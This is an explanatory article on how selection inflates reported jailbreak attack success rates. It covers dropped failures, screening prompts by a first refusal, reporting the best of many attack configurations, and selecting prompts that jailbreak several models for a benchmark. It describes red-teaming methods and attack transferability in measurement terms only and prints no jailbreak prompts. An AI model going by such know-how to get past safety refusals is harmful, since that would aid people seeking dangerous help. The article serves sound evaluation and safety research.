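# Selection bias in reported attack success rates: hand-picked prompts and the best of many configurations

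## What an attack success rate measures and where selection enters

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past those refusals, and red teaming is the wider practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Researchers usually summarise a jailbreak test with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success under a stated rule. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them. Researchers use the figure to argue that one model is safer than another, that a defence has worked, or that a new attack beats an old one. These arguments depend on choices that the percentage does not show, and researchers can make some of those choices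 after seeing the results.

### The parts of a test

A test starts from a seed prompt, which is a harmful request in its plain form. Researchers mostly take seed prompts from public lists. AdvBench, the list Wan and colleagues encountered most often, has 520. The attack then alters the prompt or the settings under which the model runs. Nearly every attack has several options, and a configuration is one complete set of choices for them. In PAIR, for example, a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds, following one of three published templates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) combined the three templates with one, two or three rounds, giving nine configurations of a single attack.

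An attempt is one sampled response from the target model to one prompt under one configuration. Because sampling is usually somewhat random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another.

A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases of refusal, or another model, and the choice matters a good deal. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two Llama models. Human labels put the ASR at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other; the judges' figures ran from 1.9% to 7.7%. The eight agreed on 928 responses, almost all of them failures, and split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes that the human annotator had found. When success is rare, in other words, the rate depends mostly on the responses over which judges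 disagree. (There was only one annotator, and both models are small and old, so the experiment is evidence about judges and says little about the safety of current systems.)

The last step is the rule that turns many judgments into one rate. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of goals, or seed prompts, that the attacker reached, although its name suggests a share of attacks. Usage varies, however. Wan and colleagues define ASR as a proportion of attempts, while Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define it as a fraction of requests and warn against reading it as a fraction of responses.

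*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which the rate per prompt may differ from the rate per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. On four prompts, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal, which is a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But users receive responses, and the test produced 1,640 of them. If each of the four prompts drew one bad response, the rate per response was about 0.2%. If all five responses to each were bad, it was 1.2%. The card does not report how many responses were bad, so the rate per response is unknown.

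### Estimates and estimands

Suppose a team tries two jailbreaks on one model and gets a 65% success rate for its own and 40% for an older one. The higher rate doesn't by itself show that the new jailbreak is better. Chouldechova and colleagues approach that question through a clinical trial with the same numbers, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on standard care. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor cares about other patients and so treats each percentage as an estimate of a quantity in a wider population. The quantity that a reported rate is meant to estimate is called the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, adding more patients would not have made the comparison valid, because the two estimands differ.

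To say what the estimand of a jailbreak test is, one needs a threat model, which in this framework has three parts:

- the success criteria, *s*, which state what kinds of response would count as undesirable if a perfect judge were available;
- the goal distribution, *D*, which is the population of harmful requests that the test is about;
- the conditions, *C*, which cover the attacker's knowledge, resources and constraints.

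Add the rule for combining judgments, and the estimand becomes a definite probability. With a single attempt per request it is

α = P( *s*(response, request) = 1 ), for a request drawn at random from *D*.

This quantity underlies the one-shot ASR, the success rate when each request gets a single attempt. A real test uses a fallible judge in place of *s* and a finite list of seed prompts in place of *D*. Kaur similarly argues that a harm rate always depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so a change in any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

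Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions for meaningfully comparing ASRs. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. They present the two conditions together as sufficient, and the first as also necessary.

Validity can fail even when both tests use the same judge. Let a judge catch a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly flag a share FPR of the failures. The ASR it produces will then be, on average,

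TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their worked example, an attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, would produce this result. The expected ASRs differ only because the judge overcounts successes on the first system and undercounts them on the second.

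The list of requests can also be flawed, because some may not be clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful "political activities" requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Complying with one would clearly have broken the provider's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. We can learn little about safety from a high ASR on such a list, however carefully the researchers ran the attack.

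Attack success rates, like all benchmark results, also raise the question of which population they describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. For jailbreaks, "this attack broke 60 of these 100 requests" is a different claim from "this attack breaks about 60% of requests like these", which needs an argument that the 100 are a fair sample.

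### Twelve outcomes and four figures

An invented example shows how much an attack success rate can depend on the rule for counting successes. It has four harmful requests and three configurations of one attack, and each configuration is tried once on each request.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | success | failure | failure |
| Request 2 | success | failure | failure |
| Request 3 | failure | success | failure |
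| Request 4 | failure | failure | failure |
| ASR of the configuration | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The mean ASR over the three configurations is 25%. The best-configuration ASR, the highest among the configurations tested, is 50%. Union coverage, the share of requests that at least one configuration broke, is 75%, because only request 4 was never broken. An author who reports only requests 1 and 2 under configuration A can report 100%. All four figures come from the same twelve outcomes, and they can differ this much even if the judge scored every outcome correctly.

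For any such table the mean cannot exceed the best configuration, and the best configuration cannot exceed the union. An average is never larger than the largest thing averaged, and the union includes every request that the best configuration broke. The last two are easy to confuse. Written as probabilities over requests, they are

best configuration: max over *c* of P( *c* breaks the request )

union coverage: P( at least one *c* breaks the request ).

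A reported attack success rate can come from one configuration that the researcher picks for all requests, or from counting successes where a different configuration may have worked on each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known jailbreak papers use the label "Top-1" for both, so a reader cannot rely on the label to distinguish them.

The gaps are just as wide in real data. Maple and colleagues ran their nine PAIR configurations against Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 requests. The mean ASR was 39.7%, the best configuration reached 69%, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of the requests (the union coverage).

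Each of these three rates fits a different attacker, and none is the "true" rate. The mean fits an attacker who picks a configuration at random from the list, so it depends on what the list includes. Removing the useless configuration C raises the mean in the small table from 25% to 37.5%, although the attack has not improved. The best-configuration ASR fits an attacker who must commit to one configuration and somehow knows which is strongest. Union coverage fits an attacker who tries every configuration, and it is probably the most useful of the three for a defender deciding what to repair. The 100% figure is much narrower, since it covers only configuration A on requests 1 and 2.

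### Where selection enters

Selection over requests produced the 100%. It removes rows from the table after somebody has seen which rows contain successes, so it can lower the rate as well as raise it. A developer who wanted a reassuring number could print only requests 3 and 4 under A and report 0%.

The increase from 25% to 50% comes from selection over configurations, which keeps one column and drops the rest. Luck adds to this increase because the best of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value for the configuration chosen (the winner's curse). Union coverage keeps every column but scores each request by its most successful one.

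This table cannot show selection over attempts because each cell holds only one attempt. If each cell held *k* attempts, a researcher could count a request as broken when any attempt succeeded. This would give a best-of-*k* ASR, and some of the cells marked "failure" would probably become successes.

An attacker also selects, and an attack may include a search through configurations or attempts as part of its design, so selection is not a fault in itself. Bias is the difference between the average value of an estimate and the quantity being estimated, so a figure is biased only in relation to some question. The 50% figure is exact for the strongest of three configurations on four particular requests, but it is twice the performance to expect from the attack at a typical setting. More data would not correct this overestimate. With 4,000 requests in the same proportions, the mean would still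 be 25% and the best configuration would still reach 50%, only with narrower margins of error.

### Showing that a failure exists and measuring how often it occurs

Much red teaming does not need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their criticism red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to produce examples of bad behaviour and find problems nobody had thought of. Microsoft's red team works largely in this way. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. In one case, the team found that a model which accepts both text and images was far easier to subvert through its image input. They report that it usually refused when attacked through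 text and often complied when attacked through images. They give no percentage, but the finding was useful without one because it showed the developers where the weakness was.

Selecting a successful prompt is a valid way to prove that a model can fail. If a tester tries a thousand prompts and reports the one that worked, the other 999 do not weaken the proof. Judging errors can weaken it, though. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will produce about ten false successes in a thousand, so the tester should reproduce the failure and read the response. Kaur expresses the strength of such a finding as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should multiply the odds between two hypotheses. If the procedure has a false-positive probability of ε, a reproduced finding that the model can produce some output has a ratio of 1/ε, so a false-positive probability of 1% multiplies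 the odds by 100. When the behaviour is rare, a run with no failures barely changes those odds.

A run with no harmful outputs can be strong evidence that harm is infrequent. By Kaur's calculation, zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. That bound holds only for the population from which the prompts came, and only if nobody discarded inconvenient ones. A single success is very little evidence of frequency. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it demonstrates a vulnerability without establishing how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Requests 1 and 2 under configuration A each prove that the attack can work, but reporting them as a success rate of two out of two would be misleading.

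## Choosing prompts after seeing which ones work

Five successful transcripts in a paper could come from five attempts or five thousand. Showing only successes does little harm if readers treat them as examples, but researchers sometimes use results to choose which requests count toward the attack success rate (ASR). They may drop requests on which the attack failed, favor requests they know are easy, or keep only those the model refused in a first run.

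Dropping failures raises the ASR by shrinking the denominator. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and the researchers exclude 40 of the 70 failures, the ASR rises from 30% to 50%, although the attack, the model and the responses are the same. Researchers can exclude cases for innocent-sounding reasons, such as an attack running out of time or a response coming back garbled. It is safer to leave such cases in, because an attack that runs out of time has failed, and it probably does so more often on hard requests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) studied how often benchmark prompts fail when a model answers them many times. It kept all 44 responses that ended in a technical error in the data and counted none as unsafe.

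Easy requests can also come in with a borrowed list. As Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreakRadar*, a comparison of 17 jailbreak attacks, AdvBench contains 24 requests about bombs. An attack that gets past a model's refusals on that one topic can gain more than four percentage points from what is nearly a single request. They add that many studies use only 50 of the AdvBench requests, because the full list contains improper and redundant ones. Cutting a list for quality is reasonable if whoever does the cutting reads the requests and ignores the results. If the 50 were instead requests that an earlier attack had broken, a new attack would start with an advantage that its own results could not reveal. (Researchers can make the same kind of choice with anchor prompts, whose recorded internal activations they reuse to change a model's behaviour on other prompts.)

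### Screening by a first response

Screening prompts before an attack looks more careful than the practices above. Researchers want to credit an attack only with answers the model would otherwise have refused to give, so they first send every request in its plain form, discard those the model answers, and test the attack on the rest. Because the model refused all the remaining requests, they take the baseline success rate to be zero. Benchmark builders, including the industry consortium MLCommons, also screen their seed prompts.

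A model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. If a model answers each of 100 requests 20% of the time without any attack, it will refuse about 80 of them in the first run. If researchers keep only those 80 and send them again unchanged as the "attack", the model will answer about 16. Against a baseline of zero, this looks like a bypass that works on 20% of the requests, even though resending them had no effect on the model's chance of answering. The researchers kept requests that the model happened to refuse in the first run, and that chance result did not carry over to the second. This effect is called regression to the mean.

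The size of the error depends on how much the requests differ from one another. In each row of this table, the model answers an average of 20 of the 100 requests and the screen keeps 80, but the false bypass rate ranges from 20% down to 0%.

| Chance of an answer without any attack | Requests kept | Answers when sent again unchanged | Apparent bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all 100 requests | 80 | 16 | 20% |
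| 40% for 50 requests, 0% for the other 50 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 100% for 20 requests, 0% for the other 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |

In general, let *p* be the chance that the model answers a given request in its plain form, and let μ and σ² be the mean and the variance of *p* over the list. The screen keeps a request with probability 1 − *p*, so the rate to expect when the kept requests go in again is about

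E[ *p*(1 − *p*) ] / E[ 1 − *p* ] = μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

The error is as large as the original baseline when every request has the same *p*, and it is zero when the model either always or never answers each request. A stricter screen doesn't necessarily help. If the model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 requests, and the researchers keep only those it refuses five times in a row, about 33 remain, and the model still has a 20% chance of answering each one on the next attempt. Reducing the randomness of the model's sampling helps more, because it pushes each *p* towards 0 or 1, but it doesn't help when the attack changes the sampling settings.

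A fresh control run removes the error. The researchers resend the 80 kept requests in their plain form, with the same settings and judge as the attack, and use the results as the baseline. Because the control and the attack both come after the screen, chance results in the first run don't bias the comparison between them. An attack that does nothing gets about 16 answers, the same as the control, so its estimated effect is about zero. An attack that raises the chance of an answer to 35% gets about 28 answers, a gain of 15 percentage points over the control's 20%. With an assumed baseline of zero, the estimated gain would have been 35 points.

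The control also cancels out the judge's false alarms if they are equally common in both runs. But Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may draw more of the confused responses that judges mistake for successes. They also recommend that if a study counts an attack as successful when any one of many attempts succeeds, it should give the unaltered prompt the same number of attempts.

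A single control run on 80 requests is noisy. If the chance of an answer is 20% in both the attack run and the control run, the difference between them has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a useless attack will quite often appear to gain or lose five. Repeating the control several times per request reduces the noise it contributes and takes little extra work. However, the comparison still covers only requests that the model refused in the screen. In the second row of the table, the requests that the model sometimes answers make up half of the original list but only 30 of the 80 that remain after the screen. Researchers who want a result for the original list can skip the screen and run both the attack and the control on all 100 requests.

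Real models respond unsafely to many prompts only some of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater collected five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety benchmark. For 4,923 prompts, none of the five responses was unsafe. They then collected 150 new responses to every prompt, unaltered, and 790 of those 4,923 prompts (16.0%) produced at least one unsafe response. For a second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%). A researcher who took five safe responses as proof that Qwen never responds unsafely to a prompt, and then tried a useless alteration 150 times on each such prompt, could have claimed to break about 16% of them. The share of all Qwen's responses that were unsafe barely changed, from 7.50% with five responses per prompt to 7.54% with 150.

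Some of those 790 are probably judging errors. The automated judge agreed with a human annotator on 80% of 200 responses. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, independently each time, a prompt that produced only safe responses would still have a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 attempts. The warning about screening still applies, because assuming a baseline of zero would attribute these false alarms to the attack too.

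When researchers keep a prompt because it succeeded, luck instead inflates its measured success rate. Of the 84 prompts that drew an unsafe response from Gemma in the five-response run, eight drew none in the 150 new responses. If 1,000 prompts each draw an unsafe response 1% of the time, about 49 of them will draw at least one in five responses, and each of those will show a rate of 20% or more. Reporting those rates for the 49 prompts would overstate the true rate at least twentyfold.

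Screening also hides the requests on which an attack backfires. Chu and colleagues sent all 160 of their requests to each model in plain form, without screening them, and reported the result as a baseline beside the attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.39, while the attacks averaged 0.26 and three well-known jailbreak templates scored 0.00. Chu and colleagues think the model has probably learned to recognise such templates and refuses whatever comes with them. If they had first discarded every request that the model answered, the baseline would have been zero, and no attack could have scored below it.

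### Selecting prompts for a hard benchmark

Benchmark builders sometimes want prompts that work, because a test that nearly every model passes is little use for comparing them. For *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) therefore selected prompts by how well they worked. They ran published attack methods against four small open models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B IT and OLMo 2 7B Instruct) to turn 200 harmful goals from the HarmBench benchmark into a large pool of attack prompts. They scored each prompt by how many of the four models it jailbroke and kept the 500 with the highest scores. For comparison, they drew another 500 at random from the same pool.

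They then tested both sets on ten models that had not been used to select the prompts. These included newer and larger relatives of the original four, reasoning models, models from unrelated families, and models specialised for work such as coding or health care. Effectiveness, defined as the ASR averaged over the evaluated models, was 81.8% for the selected prompts and 53.1% for the random ones. In a second version of the benchmark, where each attack runs over several turns of conversation, the figures were 77.5% and 46.0%. Success on a few models evidently predicts success on others, and choosing prompts on that basis raised effectiveness by about 30 percentage points in both versions.

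The attacks did not, however, reach more of the goals in the single-turn version. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of the 200 goals on which at least one prompt worked, averaged over the evaluated models. It was 66.9% for the selected set and 66.7% for the random set. The selected set contained no prompt at all for 45 of the 200 goals, compared with 10 for the random set, and it had more working prompts for the goals that remained. An ASR over prompts can therefore rise by 28.7 points while the share of goals that an attacker could reach stays the same. (The result was different in the multi-turn version, where this share rose from 59.5% to 76.1%.)

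This kind of selection is legitimate for a hard benchmark. Every model gets the same 500 prompts, and the builders disclose that they chose prompts for their success. Because the selecting models and the evaluated models are different, a prompt that succeeded only by luck during selection has no special advantage later. The 81.8% is therefore a fair measurement of how these 500 prompts perform on those ten models, but it is misleading if read as the typical success rate of jailbreaks. The 53.1% is closer to a typical rate for the pool, but it also depends on which attack methods the builders included.

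Comparisons between models seem to survive the selection better than the percentages do. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in five ways, for instance by doubling its size or by excluding every prompt in the original version, and compared how each version ranked the ten models. The rank correlation with the original order, which would be 1 for identical rankings, ran from 0.82 to 0.96. They also suspected that a benchmark built with Llama models might be unfairly hard on other Llama models. Leaving that family out of the selection lowered the ASR on Llama 3.1 70B only from 93.8% to 93.6%. (One result is in doubt: their text puts every evaluated model above 60%, but one of their tables gives 7.0% for a variant of Llama 3 8B.)

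Selecting prompts for success made the benchmark less able to separate models. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, 39 had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals with the random prompts, but only 32 did with the selected prompts. When most prompts break most models, the scores cluster near the top. A builder who cares more about ranking models than about exposing failures may therefore prefer a less aggressive selection.

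### Recovering the rate for the whole pool

Starting with the prompts most likely to fail is also sensible when testing resources are limited, and this was the main purpose of the study by Broadwater and Broadwater. They collected five responses per prompt and trained a model on the results to predict failure from a prompt's wording and meaning. They used the model to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, scoring each one with a version that had not been trained on that prompt or others with the same intent. They wanted to see how many failures the top tenth of the ranking would contain once they had collected the 150 new responses.

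For Qwen, 201 of the 493 top-ranked prompts (40.8%) failed at least once, compared with 16.0% of the whole pool of 4,923, a ratio of 2.54. For Gemma the ratio was 1.87. Broadwater and Broadwater ran a smaller test on Qwen with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public benchmark, with and without a safety instruction and under two scoring rules. The four ratios ranged from 1.25 to 4.98. The highest is nearly useless as an estimate because it is based on one failure among 31 chosen prompts and two in the pool of 309. The two AIRBench ratios, 2.54 and 1.87, deserve much more weight.

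A tester who reported 40.8% as Qwen's rate would be badly wrong about the pool, and Broadwater and Broadwater themselves warn against reading rates among selected prompts in this way. Yet targeted testing can still yield a pool-wide rate if the tester chooses prompts by chance, with known probabilities, and gives every prompt some chance of selection. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to the probability of selecting that prompt. For a pool of *N* prompts, let *y* be 1 if a tested prompt fails and 0 if it does not, and let π be its probability of selection. The estimate is

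pool-wide rate = (1/*N*) × sum of *y*/π over the tested prompts.

A prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents itself and nine similar prompts that the tester didn't select. Using the published Qwen counts, suppose the tester takes all 493 top-ranked prompts and a random tenth of the remaining 4,430. Of those 4,430 prompts, 589 would fail.

| | Prompts in the pool | Probability of selection | Prompts tested | Expected failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
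|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of the ranking | 493 | 1 | 493 | 201 | 1 | 201 |
| All other prompts | 4,430 | 0.1 | 443 | 58.9 | 10 | 589 |
| Total | 4,923 | | 936 | 259.9 | | 790 |

The plain rate among the tested prompts is 259.9/936, or 27.8%. The weighted rate is 790/4,923, or 16.0%, which is the rate for the pool. The weighted estimate is a little less precise than one from a simple random sample of 936 prompts, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.1, because weighting multiplies the chance variation in the second row's failure count by ten. However, the random sample would contain only about 150 failing prompts, compared with about 260 in the targeted sample.

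Broadwater and Broadwater could compute the pool-wide rate directly because they had tested every prompt 150 times to check their method. A tester who followed up only the top tenth could not recover that rate by any weighting, because the other nine tenths would have had no chance of selection and the formula does not cover prompts with π = 0. Hand-picked prompts raise a similar difficulty, since nobody knows how likely a researcher was to choose each one. Weighting also cannot turn the 81.8% from *Jailbreak Distillation* into a typical rate, because the selection rule excluded the lower-scoring prompts.

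### Requests that are not harmful

A baseline can also be high because the requests were never harmful. Chu and colleagues derived 16 categories from the usage policies of five companies and compiled ten requests for each. They picked some requests by hand from earlier lists, generated others with a language model, and had two annotators check that each one violated the policy for its category. Even so, the models answered many of them without any attack. The baseline ASR ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B.

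The baseline differs enormously between categories. Averaged over the models, it is 0.03 for illegal activities and 0.08 for terrorist content, but 0.83 for adult content, 0.86 for political activities and 0.94 for failing to disclose the use of AI. Six of the 16 categories have baselines of 0.78 or more, and the other ten have 0.34 or less. Averaging the published figures within each group gives a surprising result:

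| | Baseline ASR | Average ASR under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six categories with high baselines | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Ten categories with low baselines | 0.15 | 0.46 | +0.31 |
| All 16 categories | 0.41 | 0.54 | +0.13 |

The attacks roughly tripled the success rate on the ten categories that models usually refuse, but made the models less likely to answer requests in the other six. Including requests that a model answers without an attack therefore raises the overall ASR, which makes the models look less safe, and shrinks the gain over the baseline, which makes the attacks look weaker.

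In the adult category, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about using dating apps or about how paid websites charge their members, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid a model to answer. They checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, and judged only one a clear violation and seven borderline. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something the policy forbids, such as writing campaign material for particular groups, and don't give it a campaign to work on. A model that says yes and asks for details has not yet produced anything forbidden. In the sample responses they read, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

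Chu and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion from this category. They noted that OpenAI explicitly prohibits political activities, but jailbreaks still reached an ASR of at least 0.80 there on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought a high baseline reveals a shortcoming in the models' safety training, perhaps because the trainers paid less attention to topics that seem less harmful, or because the companies accepted less safety to make the models more useful. They judged each question by its content and deliberately did not consider the model's response.

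That standard suits a list of forbidden topics better than it suits an ASR, which counts responses. If answering a question breaks no rule, an answer is not a successful attack, whatever the topic. But Chu and colleagues have a point about requests that a policy clearly forbids, because a model that complies with them without any attack has a serious fault. The audit doesn't show how many of the 160 requests are of that kind, because its line-by-line review covered only ten. Of those ten, between one and eight are harmful, depending on how many of the seven borderline requests count.

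Deleting every request that the model answers without an attack would replace a high baseline with a false baseline of zero, repeating the screening error. It would remove many harmless requests, but also the harmful ones on which the model fails without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend choosing requests so that a compliant response meets the stated criteria for success. Annotators can check this by reading each request against the policy before any model has answered it, so that the list does not depend on the results.

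## Reporting the best of many configurations

Researchers can keep every request in the denominator and still inflate the attack success rate (ASR) by choosing among configurations. They try ten templates or fifty parameter settings of one attack, then report the highest ASR in the abstract. Maple and colleagues want to change this practice. They add that researchers often compare a new attack with a single configuration of each older one, so the new attack may have benefited from a search that the older ones did not get.

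### Why the best rate exceeds the mean

Some configurations really are better than others. The one that came top probably also had good luck in its test. The gap between the best observed rate and the average configuration is the sum of these two parts:

best observed rate − mean true rate = (true rate of the chosen configuration − mean true rate) + (best observed rate − true rate of the chosen configuration).

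A configuration's true rate is the rate it would show over an unlimited supply of similar requests. The gap between the best measured rate and the mean is partly a real difference, because the best configuration's true rate is above average, and partly luck, because its measured rate is above its true rate. The real difference would remain if somebody repeated the test, but the luck would on average vanish in a repeat with new requests, an effect known as the winner's curse. Readers can work out roughly the total gap from a published best rate and mean, but not how much of it is luck.

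### How much luck to expect

Suppose that 50 configurations all have a true ASR of 20%, and that researchers test each one on its own random sample of 50 requests, with one attempt per request. Any differences between the observed rates are then due to chance. Each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The chance that a given configuration succeeds on 16 or more of its 50 requests (at least 32%) is about 3.1%. But the chance that all 50 configurations stay below 32% is 0.969 to the power of 50, or about 21%. In the other 79% of such studies, the researchers can report an ASR of 32% or more for an attack whose true ASR is 20%.

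The expected best follows from the same reasoning. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one configuration breaks at most *x* requests, then the chance that the best of *n* independent configurations breaks at most *x* is *F*(*x*) to the power of *n*. For the 50 configurations, the average of that distribution is 16.7 requests out of 50, or about 33%. A bell curve gives a shortcut that is close enough for most purposes:

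expected best ≈ *p* + *a* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *m* ),

where *p* is the common true rate, *m* is the number of requests per configuration, and *a* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *a* is 0.85 for three configurations, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. With 500 requests each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the expected best of 50 falls to about 24%.

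| Configurations, all with a true rate of 20% | Expected best, 50 requests each | 100 requests each | 500 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| 10 | 29% | 26% | 23% |
| 50 | 33% | 29% | 24% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations, and most of it comes from the first few. A team that tunes its own attack over ten configurations on 100 requests, and runs an equally good older attack once, should expect to report a success rate of 26% for its own attack and 20% for the older one.

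Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, described this effect for decisions in general. Their decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof short enough to repeat. Let *r* be an observed rate and θ a true one, let *w* be the configuration with the highest observed rate, and let *b* be the configuration with the highest true rate. Then

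*r*(*w*) − θ(*w*) ≥ *r*(*w*) − θ(*b*) ≥ *r*(*b*) − θ(*b*).

The left inequality holds because no configuration has a higher true rate than *b*, and the right one holds because no configuration has a higher observed rate than *w*. Which configuration is *b* doesn't depend on the results, so the last expression averages zero and the other two average zero or more. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or independence between configurations.

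The middle expression matters for anyone who wants a worst case, because the best observed rate is, on average, higher than even the true rate of the strongest configuration. A safety team that deliberately reports the strongest configuration tested therefore also needs to allow for luck.

### Shared requests and real differences

In practice, researchers run every configuration on the same list of requests, and some requests are easy for all of them. An easy list raises all 50 rates together, so only variation that the configurations do not share can put one ahead of the others. Suppose half the requests succeed 40% of the time under every configuration and the other half never do. The mean is still 20%, but the expected best of 50 on 50 requests falls from 33% to about 31%. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, all 50 configurations score exactly 20%, and reporting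 the best one adds no bias. Smith and Winkler made the same point with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low. The higher estimate has a 75% chance of being too high if the errors are independent, but a 50% chance if they always agree.

Testing every configuration on the same list of requests offers less protection when different configurations suit different requests. If the model responds without any randomness, each configuration either breaks a given request or does not, and running the winner again on the same 50 requests would reproduce its score exactly. That score is still biased upwards as an estimate for the population of requests, because the winner may simply suit these 50 and do worse on the next 50.

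The upward bias in the best observed rate is also smaller when the configurations truly differ, because one that is clearly ahead can come first without luck. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values were equal, the winner's estimate exceeded its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess fell to 0.54 with one standard error between neighbours, 0.21 with two and 0.07 with three. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007); the original paper gave only 0.22 for a spacing of one standard error because of a simulation error. For three configurations with true rates of 35%, 40% and 45%, each tested on its own 100 requests, the spacing is about one standard error. The best observed rate would be two or three percentage points too high on average, and the truly best configuration would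 have the highest observed rate about 73% of the time.

With many configurations, the two parts of the gap divide neatly if the true rates themselves follow a bell curve. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true rates and σ the standard error of each measurement. Then

expected gap ≈ *a* × √( τ² + σ² ),

and luck makes up a share σ² / (τ² + σ²) of it. If 50 configurations average 20% with a standard deviation of five points, and each gets 50 requests of its own, the expected best is about 37%. Of the 17 points above the mean, about 7.5 are real and 9.4 are luck.

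This calculation also suggests correcting each observed rate by pulling it towards the mean in proportion to the share of the variation that is due to luck. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version that combines each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values. Ben-Haim accepts that this removes the bias but asks where the probabilities would come from. With many configurations, they can be partly estimated from the results, since observed rates that vary no more than their standard errors suggest that the configurations differ little. Retesting the chosen configuration on fresh requests requires no such assumptions.

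### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute over a leaderboard turned on this division between real difference and luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, which scores language models from the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. The scores measure preference and have nothing to do with jailbreaks, but the selection works in the same way. Some developers tested several private variants of a model and published a score only for the one they preferred. In data from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. (They identified the developers mostly by asking the models who had made them, so the counts are approximate.)

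They also tried the practice themselves. They submitted the same version of a small model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical submissions must be due to chance, but the 38-point gap may partly reflect a real difference between the two versions.

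The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently. In one passage ten variants add about 100 points, and in another 20 variants add about 50. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note with the same objections, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. On this view, finding the best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and only the gain from luck is bias.

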